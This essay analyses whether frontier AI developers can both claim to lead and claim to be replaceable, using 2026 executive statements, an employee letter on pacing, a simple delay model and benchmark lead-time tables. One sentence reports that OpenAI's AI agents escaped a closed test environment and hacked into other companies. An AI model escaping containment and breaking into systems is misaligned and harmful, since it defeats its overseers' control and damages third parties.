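# Can an AI developer both lead the field and be replaceable?

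## What are the two claims, and why do they seem to conflict?

The *frontier* is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached, and a frontier AI developer is a company that builds models at or near that level. The *leader* is the company whose best model sets the frontier, whether or not the public can use that model. Executives of frontier developers regularly make a *leadership claim*, saying that their company is at the front of the field. When asked why they do not slow down, many of the same executives make a *replaceability claim*, saying that others would carry on without them and little would change.

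The claims look inconsistent because if a company sets the frontier, the frontier should be lower without it, at least for a while. If its absence would change nothing, it is hard to see in what sense it leads.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down. Soon after, in July 2026, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had already given a partial answer, that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But that pressure concerns how slowing would hurt the company, while the replaceability claim is about what slowing would do for the world.

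### Why the question became practical in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By the summer of 2026 several leading companies wanted one. On June 4 Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The employees' statement came out a week later and eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. Then, on September 12, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*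 (Berkowitz, 2026). That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead without waiting for the government. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) noted that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but their proposals depended on doing it together. Companies that ask for a slowdown while saying that none of them can slow alone should explain what one company's slowing would achieve.

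### Who the developers are, and what a frontier model takes

Berkowitz lists the four biggest developers as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains large models. In September 2026, it joined those four companies and the chipmaker Nvidia at the White House for talks on a voluntary safety accord, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Axios reported in the summer that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap with American models.

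Building a frontier model starts with *pretraining*, in which a large cluster of chips adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that make it up, until it predicts text and other data well. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. All this takes compute (the computing power for training, testing and running models), a lot of data, skilled staff, and money. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the report behind the company's call in June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the staff's work into engineering (writing code and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). AI now does much of the engineering. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase.

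Favaro and Clark also think that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a company can run and how fast. If they are right, a rich rival can buy most of what the leader has. The exception is the leader's best model, which has become a research tool and which the leader can keep to itself.

### Comparing two histories

A claim about what would change if a company stopped is a *counterfactual* claim. It compares the course of events in which the company carries on with another in which the company holds back and everyone else is free to respond. Pick some level of capability. Let T be the date at which the frontier reaches that level if the company carries on, and T′ the date at which the frontier reaches it if the company holds back. The *delay* that the company causes is then

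delay = T′ − T.

The delay is a different quantity from the *lead*, which is the time the runner-up needs to reach the leader's present level, though one might expect the two to be about equal. They can differ because, once the leader has stopped, rivals may hire its staff, lose the chance to copy its work, or change their own plans.

Neither progress during a pause nor a change of leader shows how long the pause delayed the frontier. If a company pauses for six weeks and the best model in the world improves in that time, the pause may still have held the frontier back, since the frontier might have moved further without it. Favaro and Clark write that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and would accomplish much less than a joint pause. That can be true even if T′ is well after T, since the new front-runner might take months to get to where the old one would have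 been.

### Ways of holding back

"Stopping" covers several actions, and they do different things to the frontier.

In a **shutdown**, a company permanently stops building frontier models. If it also withdraws its existing models, the frontier drops to the runner-up's level and rises again from there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely, though he currently considers stopping "infeasible and undesirable".

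A **pause** is temporary, and the company keeps its existing models, so the frontier stays where it is until a rival passes it or the company resumes. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

In a **delayed training run**, a company starts training one model late but continues its other work, so the finished model may be delayed by less than the start was. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the decision.

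A **withheld release** means that the model exists but the public cannot use it. In June 2026, only a small number of vetted organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos model because of its skill at cyberattacks, according to Philstar (2026). Withholding a model does not lower the frontier, which includes models that developers use only internally. It can also leave the pace of the leader's own research unchanged. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the month before it announced Mythos, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Withholding a release mostly affects customers and rivals who might have learned from the model's outputs. To slow its own research, a company has to restrict its own use. Anthropic has begun to do this on a small scale, with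 an experimental 14-day wait before it applies a frontier-advancing model to research on more capable successors.

Most of the 2026 proposals use the word *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz thought the employees' statement drew so many signatures partly because it separated pacing from pauses and shutdowns. The claim that pacing by one company would achieve little doesn't imply that shutting the company down would also achieve little.

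### What leading can mean

The most natural meaning of leading the field is having the best model today, though even this is less definite than it sounds. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race", but most of the evidence was commercial: two profitable quarters in a row, a coming stock market listing, and success against OpenAI "at its own game". A company can earn the most money without having the most capable model, and only the model is relevant to where the frontier is.

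Leading can also mean improving fastest, although the company that is improving fastest may still be behind. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The comparison is with Anthropic's own past, so it cannot show that the company is improving faster than its rivals.

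A company may instead mean that it leads in safety practice. Anthropic's founding strategy rests on this idea, which it calls the *race to the top*. When one company adopts a good practice, job candidates and customers come to expect it, which pushes other companies to match it. Amodei writes that this works better from the lead but still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes that as a concession, because a company that can pull others upward from second place does not need to be first in capability to do so.

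In its most ambitious sense, leading the field means having a lead that rivals cannot close. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI offers no such lead, because the competition has no finish line, knowledge leaks quickly to followers, and developers change places on the leaderboards every month. They are writing mainly about the United States and China, but much of the argument applies to companies too. They think the best case for a lasting lead is AI that improves itself, since the leader's advantage could then compound. But they doubt that even this lead would last, because returns tend to diminish and limits on hardware and electricity would slow progress.

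### What being replaceable can mean

The weakest version of the replaceability claim is that the technology will come eventually, which means that T′ in the notation above is some finite date. Karpf would dispute even this, because he holds that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that regulation can change what companies find it profitable to build. But even if the claim is true, it gives no reason against holding back, because T′ could be years after T. Amodei himself believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

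A much stronger version is that the technology will arrive *on the same date*, so that T′ = T and the delay is zero. This is what "it would change nothing" literally means, and it is the only version that someone could, at least in principle, check by measurement alone.

Another claim is that the result would be *no better*, which leaves T′ open. A real delay might still do no good, because less careful developers catch up in the meantime or because people wait longer for new medicines. Favaro and Clark, for example, warn that a slowdown which lets the least cautious actors catch up "could leave everyone less safe". To assess this claim, we need to know who would take over, how they would behave, and what the lost or gained time is worth.

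Two other common statements sound like claims of replaceability but are not. One is that a company would lose too much by slowing down alone. Axios called the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both cooperate. One player's cooperation makes a large difference to the outcome, but the benefit goes to the other player. The analogy therefore explains why a company would not stop, but it doesn't support the idea that stopping would be pointless. The other statement is that a private company has no right to decide the matter. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. That is a view about authority, and one can hold it regardless of how much delay a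 company would cause by stopping.

With the meanings apart, most of the pairs turn out to be compatible.

| Leadership claim | "It comes eventually anyway" | "It comes at the same date" | "The result is no better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model today | No conflict | Conflict, unless the lead is close to zero | No conflict |
| Fastest progress | No conflict | Conflict over future levels, if the company is at or near the front | No conflict |
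| Best safety practice | No conflict | No conflict | No conflict; the leadership claim supports it |
| A position rivals cannot catch | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict, if the reason is that others would take over |

The bottom row is the easiest to settle. If no rival can catch the company, none can replace it, so an executive who tells investors that it can't be caught and regulators that it can be replaced has contradicted himself. In the row on safety practice, the leadership claim strengthens the argument from replaceability, because if the most careful developer leaves, its replacement will be less careful. But a company that says rivals copy its good practices needs to explain why they wouldn't also copy its restraint.

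Most of the dispute concerns the claims that a developer has the best model today and that, without it, the same capabilities would arrive on the same date. Whether these conflict depends on the size of the lead. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", a figure he offered to explain why Anthropic's six-week delay was "very substantial". If six weeks is substantial for a company's position in the race, a similar delay at the frontier could matter too, and anyone who dismisses it has to argue that the extra weeks would be of little use.

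## What have AI executives said about leading and about stopping alone?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast." The claim appears in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the dangers of AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

Amodei leads up to that sentence about companies by arguing that the recipe for such AI is so simple that the right combination of data and raw computation almost produces it by itself. People were therefore probably bound to build it from the moment they invented the transistor. He then argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would carry on. He sees no way to talk them out of it, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a ban.

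Most of this is the weak claim that AI will come eventually, which doesn't settle what happens if one company stops. That leaves the sentence itself, where "nearly" means he is claiming a small delay, which is weaker than claiming none. He doesn't say how long the delay would be, or whether it depends on which company stops.

In the same essay, he also proposes that governments hold some AI builders back by denying autocracies chips and the equipment to make them. He expects this to work for a few years, until the autocracies produce their own, and says democracies could use that time to build more carefully. So the simple recipe requires chips, which are hard to get. Anthropic's American rivals already have a lot of them, which is presumably why he expects those rivals to take over so quickly.

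Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei makes modest claims about leadership. He writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document *scaling laws*, the finding that AI systems get predictably better with more compute and training. He also writes that AI, by writing much of Anthropic's code, was "already substantially accelerating the rate of our progress". Neither claim implies that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI or Google. He does attribute considerable influence to single companies over how AI is built, as opposed to when it arrives. He calls it a "no-brainer" for them to take voluntary safety measures and to encourage others to follow.

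Ten months earlier, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (March 2025), he had described a case in which he thought one company's restraint could also affect timing. He said Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure about being the company to set off a race. Withholding the model did not lower the frontier, but the worry makes sense only if one company's release can change how fast the others go.

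### A front-runner that would lose its place

The two claims appear closer together in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published on June 4, 2026. Most of it is about how fast Anthropic is moving. For example, the company gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up some code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

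Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

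The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and had its models suggest a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. But when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

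Like the figures on merged code, these results compare Anthropic with itself, not its rivals. Favaro and Clark come closer to comparing them when they write that Anthropic's engineers are "among the best in the world at building these systems", but that claim is about people, and it could be true of several companies.

The strongest claim to leadership is indirect and comes in the passage on pausing. Favaro and Clark write that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is". That is true only if the lab that pauses is in front, and readers would have had Anthropic in mind. Scientific American, reporting on the post, called Anthropic one of the fastest-moving companies at the frontier.

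Favaro and Clark think a lone pause "accomplishes much less" mainly because it would not create the "wider deliberative process" that is currently missing. They think such a process would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Checking would be hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly carried on "could inherit the lead". They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

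This is a version of the claim that stopping alone would lead to no better result, judged here by public deliberation. It is more of an assertion than an argument. Favaro and Clark don't discuss the possibility that governments might well start deliberating if the leading company stopped and explained that it was frightened of what came next.

Fortune (2026) noted that the post appeared just as Anthropic, by then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company was also making a case to those investors. Karpf mentions its boast of a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion, meaning the revenue available if it could sell to every possible customer. That figure doesn't by itself show that Anthropic will win that revenue.

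### What slowing alone would cost

By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself, but he gave a different reason why Anthropic could not simply start one. In January he had stressed that others would carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This implies that an uncoordinated slowdown would sacrifice at least one of them, which is an argument about what would be lost rather than about whether Anthropic is replaceable.

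His plan has three steps, and Anthropic acted alone only on the first. That step gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. This makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow development. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of this agreement are legally difficult without government help. The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

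A small part of the January argument remains. Amodei writes that not building AI at all deprives people of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In January, the argument was that a company that dropped out would make room for another company. Here, a foreign state seems to replace the whole democratic world's effort, since OpenAI and Google would still be developing AI if only Anthropic stopped.

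Part 2 of the essay, published on November 30, has the most direct statement on how a leader affects the field. Amodei admits to "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. He says the race to the top works better from the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He doesn't explain how the acceleration works. But if a company speeds up the others by being ahead, it should slow them down at least a little by holding back. This differs from the view that the others would do the same work nearly as fast without it.

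Amodei also writes in the essay that Anthropic was founded on the idea that a company operating in this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. That is the opposite of being replaceable, although the claim is about how dangerous AI is, not when it arrives. Mowshowitz, who went through the essay two days later, argued that by racing toward superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, Anthropic pushes other companies to run both races. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate.

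Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A company can only give up part of a lead it has, so he is claiming that Anthropic is ahead, but ahead in business. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

Amodei still rejects stopping altogether. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason depends on what others would do.

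Anthropic announced its training delay and its 14-day wait on using new models for research alongside the essay. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, cites Reuters' observation that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier company. Anthropic's voluntary wait is thus about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it says it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Competition is an obvious explanation for the gap, though a company might also start with a short wait because it has never tried one. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before, were up about 8% on the news, at $98.85 in early trading.

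### The lead of a country

Some of what Anthropic says about leading refers to the United States and its allies. In a paper with two scenarios for the US and China in 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which it calls the most important ingredient for frontier models. It says their task now is largely to avoid wasting that lead.

In January Amodei argued that stopping was hopeless because authoritarian states would carry on. By November, as Mowshowitz summarises him, he was saying that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. On this argument, being ahead makes a slowdown possible. The same reasoning could apply to a company that is ahead of its rivals, but its lead may be much shorter than a country's, and it has nothing like export controls to protect that lead.

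### OpenAI

OpenAI's statements in 2026 are mostly about who should decide. On June 3, OpenAI argued that governments should set the rules. Chan and O’Brien (2026), in *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a ‘Pause’ in AI Development*, presented this as a different approach from Anthropic's, but it was not a reply, since it appeared a day before Anthropic's post.

In July Sam Altman spoke to reporters on Capitol Hill about a "need to pace", according to Axios. Axios also reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The company published an endorsement when the statement came out. It expects that AI may at some point speed up the development of frontier models so much that "the world will need to pace" progress, and it hopes to contribute to work led by the US government, together with other labs and open-source developers.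 In these statements, Altman and the company were talking about a future need and a joint response. They did not rank OpenAI against its rivals or say what would happen if it slowed down alone.

Some OpenAI employees were more specific in comments that Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, collected from people who signed the statement. Leo Gao, a member of the technical staff, wrote that companies must coordinate because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Jason Wolfe thought that competition by default rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. Vie McCoy supported the statement because it asks the government for something the labs cannot do on their own.

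Gao describes what companies are willing to do, Wolfe what they get rewarded for, and McCoy what it takes to build institutions for the whole field. None of them argues that it would be useless for OpenAI to stop. Gao's point needs some qualification, because by Altman's account OpenAI at least partly halted its work after the July break-in. A company will evidently stop for a time to fix a problem of its own. Gao doubts that it would stop, and stay stopped, out of concern that the whole field is moving too fast.

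### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees' statement, published on July 28, 2026, says that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. It says that the world's leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. For that reason, it says, industry, governments and society may need "the option to buy time".

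The statement's signatories say that both companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" against slowing the *acceleration* of AI, a milder step than halting. They add that the world lacks the tools to deliberately pace "frontier-wide progress." They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The statement's signatories make both claims, but about a group of companies. They call their employers "leading" and say that each is under pressure, which is easy to believe of several closely matched companies. They don't say how much the frontier would slow if one company acted on its worries, and they disagreed about much else. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, who works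 on misalignment at OpenAI, could imagine wanting an indefinite ban in the near future, while McCoy opposed stopping.

The public list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The count had reached 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with each company's staff count on LinkedIn.

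| Employer | Signatures on the July 28 list | Signatures in Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not given | not given | not given |

The shares are rough. The figure of 10,219 employees is probably for DeepMind, since Google as a whole employs far more, but the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business. Still, the complaint about competitive pressure came most often from Anthropic employees, who supplied nearly half of the first-day signatures and, relative to company size, about three times as many as OpenAI employees. A few weeks later, Karpf described Anthropic as winning.

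Many senior staff signed. Anthropic's signatories included Amodei, Clark, chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and two other co-founders, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's included chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen, and head of safety Saachi Jain. Amodei is the only chief executive among the key figures Mowshowitz lists from the large developers.

Google DeepMind and Meta are less prominent in the public argument over slowing down alone, but senior people at both companies signed the statement, which shows that they accept its account of the pressure. The signatories include Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, who leads work on safety and alignment there; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta. Signing does not commit them to a view about their employer's rank or about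 what would happen if that company were absent. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that companies have incentives to go as fast as they can even if there are risks.

Mowshowitz found SpaceXAI "conspicuously missing" from the signatures. Elon Musk did respond favourably to Amodei's essay in September, as Altman did, but supporting a joint slowdown doesn't show what either man thinks a lone one would achieve.

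Mowshowitz also quotes a comment from someone he calls only Nick, who used to think that slowing down was pointless. Nick thought that pausing for a year at the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, "wouldn't have changed anything", because nobody could have used the time. For the same reason, Amodei saw little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023. Nick now thinks that six more months might decide how things go, because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster. People can easily confuse the argument that nobody could use the extra time with the argument that someone else would carry on, but only the second is a claim that a company is replaceable.

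### The statements side by side

| Speaker | Date | Leadership claim | Claim about stopping or slowing alone | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | March 2025 | Had an early Claude that it chose not to release | Releasing it might have set off a race, so restraint can matter | Foreign-policy specialists |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Early work on scaling laws; Anthropic is speeding up | Others would build it "nearly as fast" | General public and policymakers |
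| OpenAI | June 3, 2026 | None in the passage reported | Companies should not set the rules alone | General public and policymakers |
| Favaro and Clark, Anthropic | June 4, 2026 | Anthropic is speeding up; by implication, it is the front-runner | A lone pause changes who leads and "accomplishes much less" | General public, with a share sale coming |
| Altman | July 2026 | None in the remark reported | There is a "need to pace" | Reporters at the US Congress |
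| Employees of several companies | July 28, 2026 | Their employers are "leading" as a group | Each company is under pressure not to slow alone | US government |
| Amodei | September 2026 | Anthropic is one of the frontier companies | Joint pacing would protect commercial advantage | Governments and other companies |
| Amodei | November 30, 2026 | Anthropic has had a "commercial lead" to give up | Stopping is infeasible, but being ahead "accelerates the field" | Legislators, general public and shareholders |

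The common objection in the table is that a company that slows alone will lose its place, or will achieve much less than a joint slowdown would. Nobody says that stopping alone would change nothing. Amodei comes closest in his sentence from January, but even there he allows for some delay.

The leadership claims are also weaker than one might expect. Executives say that their company is getting faster or has a commercial lead, and Favaro and Clark leave readers to infer that Anthropic is in front. None of the statements in the table includes an estimate of how far the leader is ahead of the runner-up. Amodei does give a rough estimate, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that "nearly as fast" could mean a few months behind.

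## How long would the frontier be held up if the leader stopped?

Amodei's "few months" describes the lead, but the replaceability claim is about how long the frontier would be delayed if the leader stopped. A simple model connects the two and shows what else one would need to know.

### A model with two companies

Suppose we measure an AI model's capability as a single number, in months of progress at the leader's normal pace. A rival three months behind is then as capable as the leader was three months ago.

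Let g be the runner-up's distance behind the leader, and let r be the runner-up's pace after the leader stops, as a multiple of the leader's normal pace. Let T be the distance from the leader's present level to some target, such as the first AI that can do all of an AI company's research.

If the leader carries on, it reaches the target after T months. If it stops for good, the runner-up has to cover those T months of progress plus the g months by which it trails, and it covers r of them each month. It arrives after (T + g)/r months, so

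delay = (T + g)/r − T.

This is the earlier formula, delay = T′ − T, with dates counted in months from today.

If the leader stops when it is 3 months ahead of the runner-up and 24 months from a target, the runner-up has 27 months of progress left to make, measured at the leader's old pace. If the runner-up matches that pace (r = 1), it reaches the target in 27 months, a delay of 3 months. At r = 0.8 it takes 33.75 months, a delay of 9.75 months. At r = 1.1 it takes about 24.5 months, a delay of about half a month.

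When r = 1, the frontier stays flat for three months while the runner-up catches up, then climbs as before, always three months late. The distance to the target makes no difference. At any other pace it matters a lot, as one can see by rearranging the formula:

delay = g/r + T × (1/r − 1).

The term g/r is the time the runner-up takes to reach the point where the leader stopped. The rest of the delay is the time the runner-up loses or gains, relative to the leader's pace, between that point and the target. This loss or gain grows with the distance to the target.

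| Distance to target (lead of 3 months) | Delay at r = 0.8 | Delay at r = 1 | Delay at r = 1.1 | Pace at which the delay is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.25 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 6.75 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 24 months | 9.75 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| 48 months | 15.75 | 3 | −1.6 | 1.06 |

The delay is zero when r = 1 + g/T, which is 1.125 for a target 24 months away. When r is higher than 1 + g/T, the target is reached early, as in the bottom row at r = 1.1. The leader's stopping causes this early arrival only if it made the runner-up faster. A runner-up already moving at 1.2 times the leader's pace would have passed the leader after 15 months anyway. It would reach the target on the same date whether or not the leader stopped, so the stop would cause no delay.

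Amodei wrote in January that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast". Read literally as a statement about speed, this means r is a little below 1. At r = 0.9, with the same lead and target, the delay is six months, twice the lead.

The pace r might fall below 1 if the runner-up had been relying on the leader's discoveries, or rise above 1 if the leader's staff, compute and customers went to the runner-up.

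### Pauses, and stops by companies that are behind

Suppose the leader stops for p months and then resumes, with r = 1. The leader reaches the target p months late and the runner-up reaches it g months late. Whichever arrives first sets the date, so the delay is the smaller of p and g. With a lead of three months, a six-week halt delays the frontier by six weeks, and a one-year halt delays it by three months, the same as stopping for good.

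Each week that the leader pauses therefore delays the frontier by a week, until the pause is as long as the lead. After that, further weeks add no delay. Favaro and Clark's view that a lone pause "accomplishes much less" than a joint one fits long pauses better than short ones.

In this model, a company that is behind causes no delay by stopping, because the leader still reaches the target after T months. The claim that the technology would arrive on the same date if a developer stopped is therefore true of every developer except the leader. If two companies are tied for the lead, neither causes any delay by stopping alone, though they might cause a long one by stopping together.

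With more than two companies, the delay depends on which remaining company reaches the target first, so the longer delays in the table require every company close behind the leader to slow down. Suppose the runner-up slows to r = 0.8, which on its own would mean a delay of 9.75 months, but a third company is five months behind the leader and keeps up the leader's old pace. The third company then reaches the target after 29 months, so the delay is only five months.

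### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that capability can be measured on a single scale, but real models are better at some things than others. It treats rivals as independent, so the leader's stop affects them only through r. It also assumes that the leads are known and that progress continues at a steady pace, though the pace may change if AI does more and more of the research.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a more detailed model of such a feedback loop, used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a six-week pause in pretraining like Anthropic's delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Even so, p in the simple formula should be the progress a company loses, which may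 be a small fraction of the time it pauses one activity.

The same model implies a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research. If developers kept to such a wait throughout the period when AI takes over the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, in force from January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions. The delay to the second milestone can be longer than the wait itself, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model, whereas the formula above counts a stop once. If only one company waited, though, the delay would still be limited by how soon its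 rivals reached the same point.

### Putting capability on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is the best available stand-in for the single number in the model. It combines results from many *benchmarks*, or standard tests for AI models. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates general capability to the expected score, and a model's ECI is the capability value that best fits its actual scores. Because the benchmarks overlap, the scale can compare models released years apart, even after the newer ones have mastered the older tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

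Converting points into months requires knowing how fast the top score rises. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a one-point rise takes about 26 days.

The uncertainty in the scores is larger than the gaps they are meant to measure. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans about five and a half months of progress. The runner-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 0.8 points lower. Epoch has since changed its statistical method. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

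### How long rivals took to match each record

Another way to measure a lead is to count the time from when a company sets a new top score until a different company releases a model that scores at least as high. This doesn't require converting points to months. The table shows this time for every record from o1, which led at the start of 2025, to Fable 5, using Epoch's scores as of September 1, 2026.

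| New top model | Developer | Released | First match from another developer | Months until match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 0.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 7.1 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.4 |
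| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1.5 |
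| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | None by mid-August | More than 2 |

The eleven completed waits range from two weeks to seven months, with a median of 3.4 months. In eight of them the lead was longer than six weeks, so if the leader had stopped completely for six weeks just after setting the record, the frontier would have been delayed by the full six weeks, assuming r = 1.

The longest waits depend on score differences too small to mean anything on this scale. Grok 4, from what is now SpaceXAI, came within 0.15 points of o3 in less than three months, and Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of GPT-5.2 Pro in less than two. Counting both as matches cuts o3's lead from seven months to less than three, and GPT-5.2 Pro's from four months to less than two.

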